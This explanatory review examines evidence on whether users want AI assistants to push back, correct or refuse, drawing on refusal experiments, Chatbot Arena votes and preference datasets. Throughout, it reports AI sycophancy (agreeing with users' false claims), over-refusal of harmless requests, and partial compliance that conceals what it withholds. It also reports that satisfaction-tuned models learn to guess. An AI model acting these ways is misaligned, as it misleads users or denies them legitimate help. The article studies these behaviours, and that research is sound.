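# Do Users Want AI Assistants That Push Back, Correct or Refuse? The Evidence

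## The question and the ways of measuring what users want

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. Their developers train them to be helpful, but also to decline some requests and to avoid telling users things that are false. These aims can conflict, because users who ask for help do not always welcome an objection, a correction or a refusal. Their reactions matter commercially, since an assistant that annoys people may lose them to a competitor. Developers also use these reactions as training data, so they influence how assistants behave. Researchers have studied them with surveys, experiments, public voting sites and logs of real conversations, which each measure something different.

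Suppose a user who wants to open a meal-delivery service pastes her business plan into a chat with an AI assistant and asks for help launching it. The plan assumes 2,000 subscribers within three months and budgets nothing for advertising. She intends to raise the starting money from relatives and neighbours with a letter that would guarantee each of them a 20% return. The assistant could call the plan inspired and write everything she asked for. It could write the launch material and tell her that nothing in the plan supports the figure of 2,000. It could explain in general terms how small firms raise money, but not write the letter. Or it could decline to help.

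### Names for the replies

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, whether for safety or for lack of ability or knowledge. Partial compliance means giving general or safe information while withholding the part judged harmful, in this case the letter. A reply can be both, because an assistant that tells the user it will not write the letter has also refused part of her request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which compares five strategies between direct refusal and full compliance, uses "partial compliance" more narrowly, for general replies that contain no apology or other sign of refusal. A user who gets such a reply might mistake general advice for the whole answer.

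The assistant's objection to the subscriber figure is pushback, meaning open disagreement with a user's claim, plan or judgment. It is also an unsolicited correction, meaning any correction, warning or moral comment that the user did not ask for. If she had asked whether the plan was any good, the same objection would still be pushback, but it would no longer be unsolicited. Pointing out unasked that her letter misspells her bank's name would be an unsolicited correction that doesn't dispute her plan.

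Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Praise for a plan is therefore sycophantic only if the plan is weak. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several older definitions. Cotra's, from 2021, describes people who "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Sharma and colleagues' narrower definition, which many researchers now use, covers responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

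Agreement and praise are also separate acts, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either without the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests for sycophantic agreement by checking whether a model repeats a user's false claim, and it includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Without that condition, a model that simply didn't know the answer could look sycophantic. This kind of test doesn't work for a business plan, which has no correct answer to check against. Someone has to judge independently that the plan is weak before praise for it counts as sycophantic, so the reliability of studies of advice and feedback depends on that judgment.

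Studies of refusals need to distinguish between declining because a request seems harmful and declining because the model lacks information or ability. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which classifies refusals in training data and model outputs, takes its title from this difference. Automatic counts can blur it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models treat political figures, found that some of the replies marked as refusals only stated that the model did not know the person. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) concludes that, inside the models, both kinds share a commitment to refuse, which then takes a form specific to each type.

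Users experience an admission of ignorance and a safety refusal differently. "I don't know the rules for food businesses in your town" sends the user elsewhere for the answer, while a safety refusal implies, and often says outright, that something is wrong with what she asked. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined responses in which models did not comply and classed the reasons given in 70% of them as ethical. Another 23% refused without giving a reason, which leaves the user to guess. Any single figure for how much refusals lower users' opinion of an assistant therefore depends on which kinds a study has pooled.

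### Loyalty as a pattern

None of the four replies is enough by itself to classify the assistant that gave it. An assistant shows conditional loyalty if it serves the user by default but will disagree, correct or refuse when it has a reason to. It shows unconditional loyalty if it complies and sides with the user whatever the request or claim. Both terms describe behaviour over many requests, and neither implies that the behaviour is admirable. Given a sound plan or an honest letter, both kinds of assistant would help and might well offer praise. They differ only when there is a reason to disagree, correct or refuse, so a test has to include many such cases. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested sixty models in nine scenes where a user pushes the model to give way, and recorded how often each vendor's models did so. Newer models held their position more often than older ones.

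An assistant can do what a user asks without siding with her. An uncensored model, which someone has altered or offers to the public so that it refuses few requests or none, may write the letter a user wants to send her neighbours and still tell her that her plan will fail. An assistant that constantly flatters users may also refuse many of their requests. Demand for uncensored models is therefore weak evidence that people want flattery.

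### Five measures

A stated preference is what people say they want when asked in general. A revealed preference is what they choose, as shown by their votes, continued use or spending. Ratings fall somewhere between the two, because raters judge a real reply but don't commit to anything by rating it.

**Stated-preference** studies ask people what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 participants in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much various qualities of an AI response mattered to them. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factual accuracy 88.7, compared with 54.2 for reflecting the person's own values. Such questions capture people's general principles, which no single conversation does. But participants could rate everything highly, because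 the sliders didn't make them trade helpfulness for accuracy. People can also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted help, but it barely predicted their choices. The effort a task required predicted them best.

**Rating after use.** The PRISM participants then sent an opening message to up to four models at once and rated each reply from 1 to 100. These ratings apply to specific texts and can be compared across replies to the same prompt, but they do not show which feature of a reply led to its score. Chen and colleagues estimated that replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, and that replies with one standard deviation more refusal or disclaimer language scored 2.1 points lower. The survey had not asked about either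 feature. These are associations, since nobody deliberately varied length or refusals.

Participants who said in the survey that they prioritised a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it, even though their ratings showed no reliable link to simple text measures of the same quality. So if users seem to value truthfulness without rewarding it, the gap could come partly from a crude measure of truthfulness.

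A **pairwise vote** is a user's choice of the better of two replies to the same prompt. The best-known collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a free public website. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure, in which a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad). The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence the choice.

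*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The researchers expected those users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. They also asked graduate students to judge a sample of the comparisons again, blind and with careful fact-checking. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This modest gap matters for studying correction because a voter who misses an error has little reason to reward the assistant that caught it.

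A vote also measures only how one answer compares with another. A user who gets a refusal on Arena has another model's answer on the same screen, so the vote doesn't measure whether a user refused in an ordinary app would think it worth the trouble to go elsewhere.

**Re-engagement** is whether a user sends another message after a given reply. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures it in conversation logs by checking whether the user writes again after the assistant's first response. The method's main advantage is that it records how people behaved when they brought their own requests and nobody asked for their opinion. Its weakness is that a user who stops writing may have given up or may have got what they needed. Continuing is ambiguous too. In one result, refusals appeared to raise re-engagement, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. The measure covers whether users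 drop out of a conversation, but not whether they close their accounts.

**Spending or switching.** Whether people pay, cancel or move to a rival is the measure closest to the commercial question. It is also the hardest behaviour to trace to a cause, because competing assistants differ in ability, style, speed and price. Measures of activity are a poor substitute, because a version with longer sessions can retain fewer users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week experiment on a deployed conversational system, with about 6,700 users in each arm. The new version retained more users at all four time horizons recorded, although its sessions were 19% shorter and active time per user did not change.

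### What "want" can mean

Saying that users "want" something may mean that they like it in the moment, that they endorse it on reflection, or that it leaves them better off. The user with the meal-delivery plan may enjoy the praise tonight and wish next month that somebody had warned her. She could also be wrong about whether launching left her better off.

Writers on AI have made similar distinctions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes users' "deep preferences" from the preferences they report and those that best explain their behaviour, and notes that deep preferences may differ from both. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) gives the example of a smoker who is trying and failing to quit. Anyone who inferred his wishes from his behaviour would conclude that he wants to smoke. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further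 and rejects the idea that preferences are the basic thing an AI system should serve.

Ratings, votes and re-engagement mostly record what users like in the moment. Survey answers are closer to their considered views, but are not necessarily a better guide. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively by making choices than by writing them down, and many did not recognise which method served them better. None of the five measures records whether the user ended up better off, because a researcher would need to know what happened to the business.

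### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into one number per model. At first it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, the research group that launched the site then moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes together and assumes that each model's strength stays fixed. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that the company now running the site has published, implements the same model. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

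P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

Published scores usually appear on a chess-like scale, a conversion that Arena calls "purely cosmetic". On the standard Elo scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 100-point lead multiplies them by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78. In the formula's own units, a 100-point lead is a difference of 0.576 between a and b, and exp(0.576) is also about 1.78. The higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1.78 / (1.78 + 1), or about 64%. The leaderboard that LMSYS published in December 2023 had GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude-2.1 at 1118, a gap of 99 points.

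Ties make the scores harder to interpret because LMSYS counted each one as half a win and half a loss. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that voters called a tie in 35% of votes between unrelated models. At that rate, a score of 64% would mean the stronger model won about 46% of all votes outright and lost about 19%.

Giving each model a single score is also a strong assumption. If A's odds against B are two to one, and B's against C are two to one, the formula sets A's odds against C at four to one without a direct comparison. Bakshi and colleagues tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. The larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against shared opponents. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the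 leaderboard.

Most reward models are based on the same formula. A reward model learns from human choices to predict which reply people will prefer, and developers then use it to train an assistant. It scores individual replies to a given prompt, so training can teach the assistant a habit that wins votes, whether or not that habit serves the user.

A leaderboard score, by contrast, averages over everything people ask. Chiang and colleagues report that an automatic filter flagged about 3% of requests on Arena as unsafe. If a model refused all of those, lost every resulting vote and split the rest evenly, it would win 48.5% of its votes, and its score would drop by only about ten points. The actual drop could be larger, because models also refuse some harmless requests, but even if voters detested refusals, the overall ranking would hardly show it. To see how people treat a refusal, researchers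 have to look at the replies to the refused prompts.

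## How users judge refusals in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can hold the question fixed, vary the reply and ask people to rate it. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, did this in two studies, one on requests that a model was unable to fulfil and one on requests that policy ruled out. They compared a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting denials. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else. Later researchers have compared refusals with full answers, and in one case with false answers, which gives a better idea of how much even a well-worded refusal lowers users' ratings.

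### Four kinds of refusal and a full answer

*Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng and colleagues, tested five response strategies, three of them taken from that earlier work. It recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Each person tried four simulated chatbots and rated eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance, for a total of 3,840 ratings. A direct refusal declined briefly, an explained refusal added a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance, which the study defined narrowly, gave only general information and never mentioned a refusal. The fifth strategy was a full answer.

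The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. Each rating is the study's figure for full answers plus its estimated effect for that strategy.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
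| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

The researchers say that partial compliance reduces negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. That holds for the increase in frustration over a full answer, which was 2.85 points for direct refusal and 1.11 for partial compliance, a 61% reduction. But the frustration rating was only about a third lower with partial compliance (3.41) than with direct refusal (5.15).

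Explaining the refusal and redirecting both raised satisfaction, but it stayed below 3 in either case, well under the scale's midpoint of 4. Only partial compliance scored above the midpoint.

Participants rated the partial replies about as transparent as the explained refusals, although the researchers had told GPT-4o to make the partial replies vague and not to mention any limit. Participants noticed that these replies fell short, rating them 1.3 points less compliant than full answers, but they couldn't have known that the vagueness was deliberate.

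This makes it hard to say why partial compliance did so well. Compared with redirection, it stayed closer to the user's topic and hid the fact that it was withholding something. Either difference could have raised the ratings. The study didn't test the reply that would matter most to an honest developer, one that gives the same general information and openly says what it is leaving out. Such a reply might score as well as partial compliance did, or it might drop towards the level of redirection.

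### How much the user's motive mattered

*Let Them Down Easy!* gave participants a motive to adopt for each question. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches as a camper, or as someone planning a crime who may need to destroy evidence. Some participants received full answers to their benign requests and refusals to their malicious ones, while the others received the reverse. Every participant therefore experienced both motives and every kind of refusal.

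The researchers concluded that motive had a negligible effect. The best predictor of satisfaction was how closely a reply matched the participant's expectations, but this is weak evidence because the same person rated both for the same reply. The stronger evidence comes from strategy, which the researchers assigned. Strategy accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, compared with 0.04% for motive.

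That second figure combines two effects that nearly cancel. Adding up the study's coefficients for each combination of motive and reply gives a direct refusal an appropriateness rating of about 3.1 when the motive was benign and 4.1 when it was malicious. The rating for a full answer fell from about 6.1 to 5.8. Participants therefore took some account of motive, but they still found it more appropriate to answer a malicious request in full than to refuse it directly.

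The same calculations also cast doubt on the study's claim that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. Calculated this way, satisfaction with a direct refusal was about 2.4 for malicious requests and 1.7 for benign ones. The researchers seem to have relied on interaction terms that can't be interpreted on their own, because in this design every refusal of a malicious request was also a refusal that suited the motive.

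The questions were also very mild, such as how vaccines work, what the benefits of a balanced diet are and which jokes have stood the test of time. The researchers deliberately chose neutral wording and checked that none of the replies contained harmful content. Participants who approved of a full answer to a "malicious" request were therefore approving of harmless information, such as an ordinary account of vaccines. This makes the experiment better evidence of how users react to over-refusal, where an assistant turns down a question it could safely answer, and participants judged that harshly. It does not show that people want assistants to help with fraud or violence. Participants were also playing a part, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took it.

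### What reward models made of the same replies

The researchers then had six automatic judges score the five kinds of reply. Five were reward models from a public ranking, and the sixth was GPT-4o with scoring instructions. The researchers used their own mild questions and 440 others that look harmful on the surface. Each question appeared in three versions, with no motive, a benign one or a malicious one.

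Unlike the participants, most of the judges changed their scores sharply when the motive changed. On the mild questions, they gave higher scores to full answers and partial compliance when the motive was benign, but to direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. On the harmful-looking questions, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. The judges often scored partial compliance lowest among the forms of refusal, although participants liked it best.

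The reward models may have been right to mark down deliberately vague replies, since the vagueness may be a real fault. Participants saw only one reply to each question, so they could not compare the vague version with a complete one. Still, the mismatch between the reward models and the participants may help explain why nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than other refusal strategies.

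OpenAI has trained newer models towards something similar. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that penalises replies according to how harmful their content is and rewards whatever help they can safely give. Models trained this way may redirect the user to something safe or give a partial answer without usable detail. The company reports that human and automated evaluators consistently preferred these replies to those from models trained to refuse, but it was assessing its own method. One of its comparisons was between two deployed models, GPT-5 and the older o3, which differ in much more than how they refuse. The result is consistent with the ratings of partial compliance, but it would be stronger evidence if outside researchers repeated it with the model held constant.

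### False answers and admissions of ignorance

The refusals discussed so far mostly concerned requests that might do harm. An assistant can also refuse when it doesn't know the answer, instead of guessing. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared reactions to true answers, false answers and refusals of this kind.

Their 599 participants, also recruited in the United States through Prolific, each saw 18 questions with replies that appeared to come from a live system. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test set of questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false reply to each question beforehand. One false reply stated that lawyers may sometimes bend the truth to protect a client. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with each reply and, if it gave an answer, how accurate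 they thought it was.

The researchers divided people into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals among the 18 replies, and two saw four. In each pair, one group saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer the question. The other also saw a short reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

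| Group | Satisfaction with true answers | With false answers | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants gave unexplained refusals close to the lowest possible score. In every group, they scored false answers more than a point higher than refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones (about 3.1 compared with 3.9).

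Participants gave the false answers an average accuracy rating of 3.1, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so this result doesn't show that people prefer answers they know to be false. On average, they seem to have found the false answers doubtful but moderately satisfying. They clearly disliked getting no answer. The wording of the question may have widened the gap between false answers and refusals, because participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer" and a refusal doesn't contain one. The instructions had also presented the study as a test of how well people judge the accuracy of AI text, and a refusal left participants with nothing to judge.

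Although participants rated refusals below 2 out of 5, they appeared to approve of refusing in general. At the end of the session, the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information averaged 4.12 out of 5. The paper labels this item as reverse-coded but doesn't make clear whether the average was calculated before or after the reversal. If it was calculated after, most participants would have rejected the statement, which seems unlikely.

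### When explanations help

Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points, from 1.23 to 1.91, when there were two refusals. With four refusals the gain was 0.18, too small to distinguish from chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can reduce dissatisfaction with an occasional refusal but cannot make up for frequent ones.

"Occasional" here means one reply in nine, which would be a high rate for an assistant answering everyday questions. The experiment did not test how users react to one refusal in a hundred conversations. Repetition may also explain some of the result, because people with two refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while people with four saw each reason twice. A reason may sound less sincere the second time, in which case more specific explanations might stay effective for longer. Explanations may also have helped a little even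 when refusals were frequent. Participants who had seen reasons finished with a less negative view of AI refusals in general, and this effect did not clearly depend on how many refusals they had met. The researchers treat that measure as exploratory.

In both experiments, users judged refusals better when they came with a reason, but still much worse than answers. The explanations in *Let Them Down Easy!* referred to the request and its possible harms, while those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment concerned only what the system could find. The first kind can sound like an accusation, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* did not survey users, so it doesn't show whether such wording makes them feel ashamed or less trusting.

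### Credit for caution

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that users trust an assistant's answers more when it sometimes admits that it doesn't know. Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 when the system never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did, but none of the differences was significant. Ratings of false answers didn't differ reliably either. Participants also didn't think that a system that sometimes refused was more confident in its other answers.

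The participants in this experiment were right to give the system no credit for refusing. Half of the answers were false in every group, so the refusals didn't make the rest more reliable. A real assistant that refused only when it was likely to be wrong would give better answers on average, and people who used it for months might notice. The result shows that users don't assume a system is careful just because it sometimes refuses, but it leaves open whether they would learn this from experience.

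The refusals had little effect on participants' opinion of the system either. After the 18 replies, participants rated it on 13 items, such as how competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it again. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was only 0.09 points higher in the group with no refusals than in the groups with refusals, and the difference was not significant. The researchers note earlier work in which people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave a prediction.

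This looks very different from *Let Them Down Easy!*, where a direct refusal cut willingness to use the chatbot again from 5.49 to 2.51 out of 7. The timing of the survey questions may explain much of the difference. Zheng and colleagues asked immediately after the refusal, while Nahar and colleagues asked at the end of a session in which the system had answered at least 14 of 18 questions. People may be angry about a refusal and still think reasonably well of the system 15 minutes later. The kind of refusal also differed between the studies, so timing is only a likely explanation. Both studies measured intentions, so conversation logs are needed to find out whether refused users actually leave.

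### Need for cognitive closure

Nahar and colleagues expected refusals to especially bother people with a high need for cognitive closure, the psychological term for wanting definite answers and disliking ambiguity. They measured this need with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain".

The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was about the same, 1.9 to 2.0 points, at low, average and high levels of the trait. The trait did matter when people judged the whole system. People one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did, while people at or below the average showed no significant difference.

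People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones. On average, they rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need for closure. The users most attracted to an assistant that always answers may therefore also be the most likely to be misled by its mistakes, though the difference is modest.

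### What the participants had at stake

Participants in both experiments were paid to react to questions that somebody else had chosen, and they did not have to act on what they read. Those in the Nahar study earned $2.94 for about 17 minutes' work and lost nothing if an answer was false. The researchers did not tell them that some answers were false until the debriefing.

This probably doesn't undermine the immediate ratings, because people who ask an assistant a real question also tend not to know, while reading the reply, whether it is false. The woman with the meal-delivery plan might be just as satisfied with a wrong answer about food licences until the council fined her, but no participant experienced the consequences of a wrong answer. A simple follow-up could tell people which answers had been false and then ask them to rate every reply again.

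Low stakes could also have made refusals seem less annoying than they are. A paid participant can go on to the next question after a refusal, whereas someone who needs the information has to look elsewhere. The lack of a second turn in both experiments could have had the opposite effect, because real users can rephrase the question or ask for part of the answer. It is unclear which effect is stronger. At least for ordinary questions, the ranking of the replies seems more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. For medical or legal questions, where people may want caution before they know the answer, even the ranking is uncertain.

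### Refusing, explaining or helping in part

Developers can raise user satisfaction most by having the assistant answer questions it could safely answer, and much less by wording refusals better. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, adding a reason to a direct refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, while giving a full answer raised it by about 3.5.

When some of the content really is harmful, partial help is the best-supported choice, but developers should not copy exactly the version that participants liked, because in it the assistant hides what it left out. An assistant asked for the letter to the neighbours could give its general advice and also tell the user plainly that it won't write the guarantee, and why. Users may like this more open answer less. Nobody has yet measured how much less, but a developer could find out with a simple test that compares the same partial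 answer with and without a sentence admitting the omission.

When an assistant doesn't know the answer, a short reason is worth including because it takes almost no effort, but it is unlikely to make the refusal popular. Participants in the Nahar study rated even explained refusals a full point below false answers, so a company that tuned its assistant on satisfaction alone would train it to guess. Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring the correctness of answers and the appropriateness of refusals separately from how users feel about them. That advice is easier to follow because a few honest admissions of ignorance did not noticeably lower people's overall opinion of the system. How often an assistant should admit ignorance depends on how much a false answer could harm the user, and a wrong drug dose could do much more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz.

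## Refusals, agreeableness and style in chatbot leaderboard votes

Unlike participants in the refusal experiments, visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) vote on replies to their own prompts, so a refusal denies them something they asked for. But the voters are volunteers, and the data reflect who they are and what they ask.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the users of one part of the site, where the models can search the web. In seven weeks it drew 11,650 users from 136 countries, who wrote 58% of their prompts in English, 12% in Russian and 7% in Chinese. They had about 24,100 conversations and cast about 12,700 votes, so many conversations received no vote. These users may not resemble the people who use an assistant at work or for personal advice.

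The prompts are also a selective sample. In the main part of the site, people mostly want problem-solving, programming help or creative writing, while those in the search section more often look up facts or want help with a decision. Someone could ask about a weak business plan in either section, but code and stories probably account for far more of the votes. Some visitors also come to test the models, which they can do by asking for something a model might refuse. Votes on refusals may therefore overrepresent people who were hoping to get past one.

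### The penalty for refusing

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons. He kept only single-prompt conversations, so that users' attempts to rephrase a refused request could not affect the vote. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier to find the refusals.

The classifier separates ethical refusals, made over concerns about safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, made for lack of ability or information. A reply counts as a disclaimer if it states a reservation but still attempts the task, for example by saying the assistant doesn't encourage gambling and then giving the betting formula. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing. Pasch had picked the labelled replies from conversations containing stock phrases such as "I cannot", so the classifier may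 do worse on refusals with unusual wording.

The last column of the table leaves out ties and is calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
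| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Pasch's main finding is that normal replies had a win rate of 36%, compared with 8% for ethical refusals. Both figures look low because he counts ties as a separate outcome. If each tie counted as half a win, as in LMSYS's early scores, normal replies would get about 52% and ethical refusals about 29%. The penalty is large by either method, but ties are hard to interpret because they can mean the user liked both replies or neither.

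Ethical refusals won only 4% of votes against normal replies, compared with 13% for technical refusals. The gap remained when Pasch controlled for which models were competing, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the prompt. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. An ethical disclaimer lowered it by only 7 points, so voters accepted a moral reservation much more readily when they also got an answer.

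Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and those that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt did slightly better too. Pasch therefore recommends including explanations and alternatives, although he measured only length and similarity to the prompt, not whether refusals contained these.

Voters chose ethical refusals slightly more often when the request was clearly sensitive. Pasch ran the prompts that drew these refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. On requests the tool classed as illicit, refusals won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%.

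Even this modest improvement may not mean that voters approved of the refusals. Both models are likely to refuse a request for something illegal, and a refusal is more likely to win or tie against another refusal than against an answer. Pasch's figures for flagged prompts don't separate those cases. The results for sexual and violent prompts are also identical to each other, as are those for the two categories of illicit request. This may be a copying error, so comparisons between individual categories need caution.

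The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes or ways to cheat in video games. Much of the penalty therefore reflects annoyance at over-refusal, which participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* also judged harshly.

### Finding preferences without choosing them in advance

Pasch decided beforehand which features of a reply to study, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a method that can find features nobody thought to look for. The method first turns each of the two replies into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. The resulting list captures how the replies differ, but people can't interpret it.

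The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each of these differences from a few features. It had 32 features available and used about four for each pair of replies. Because it used so few at a time, each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as emojis or a refusal. GPT-5 described each feature from five pairs in which the feature was especially strong, and a smaller model checked the description against 300 other pairs. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning when both replies were the same length.

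They applied this to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. On Arena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) helped most, raising the win rate by 19 points. Refusing lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowered it by 21 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14.

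These simple features explained Arena votes unusually well, achieving 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Unlike Arena voters, HH-RLHF annotators favored refusing violent or illegal requests. Replies that engaged with such requests won 14 points less often.

Movva and colleagues report that Arena voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe content over a refusal. The examples they print are all requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, which a refusal withholds. The votes mainly show that many people wanted these stories. The preference for sexual content was the same after the researchers removed every comparison containing an explicit refusal, so it did not come only from a dislike of refusals. However, a separate feature for explicit content supplied in place of a refusal changed the win rate by just one point.

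### What happens when those votes are reversed

To see how much the unsafe choices mattered, Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. The model scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, up from 8.9% with the original votes, and its overall performance did not suffer. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original votes had trained the model to score wrong replies above right ones. Even with the altered votes, it was wrong on more than half of the safety questions.

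The same change strongly affected a ranking the researchers calculated from Arena data. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newer models that ranked highest tended to lose points, which suggests they refused less often.

These shifts are much bigger than the drop of about ten points estimated earlier for a model that loses every vote on an unsafe request. Reversing a vote has a stronger effect than discarding it, because it turns the refusing model's loss into a win. The researchers had also removed maths and coding questions, so refusals probably made up a larger share of what remained. The result shows how sensitive a ranking can be to these votes, but the new order isn't necessarily right, because it is based on counting the refusal as the better reply in all 1,000 cases, and nobody asked the users whether they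 agreed.

### The same traits in other datasets

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared 10,000 Arena conversations from summer 2024 with two other datasets. One was PRISM, whose participants also wrote their own prompts. The other was MultiPref, in which expert and non-expert annotators judged replies to prompts that came from earlier collections. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which of two replies showed more of a given trait, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then checked which reply people had chosen. Their main measure, which they call strength, works out as

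strength = (2p − 1) × r

Here r is the share of comparisons in which the replies differ in the trait, and p is how often people then chose the reply with more of it. A strength of zero means that the replies never differed in the trait or that people chose the reply with more of it half the time.

Strength combines two quantities, so equal scores can hide differences. Refusing scores −0.05 on both Arena and PRISM. In 7% of Arena comparisons, one reply refused and the other did not, and people chose the refusing reply about one time in eight. In PRISM, this happened in 16% of comparisons, and people chose the refusing reply about a third of the time.

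The table shows p, calculated from the study's published agreement figures, for the traits closest to pushback and refusal. Values above 50% mean people tended to choose the reply with more of the trait.

| Trait | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 13% | 34% | 59% |
| Includes more ethical considerations | 49% | 64% | 66% |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | 41% | 48% | 53% |
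| Agrees more with the user | 66% | 56% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually wrong | 65% | 46% | 32% |
| Is more factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |

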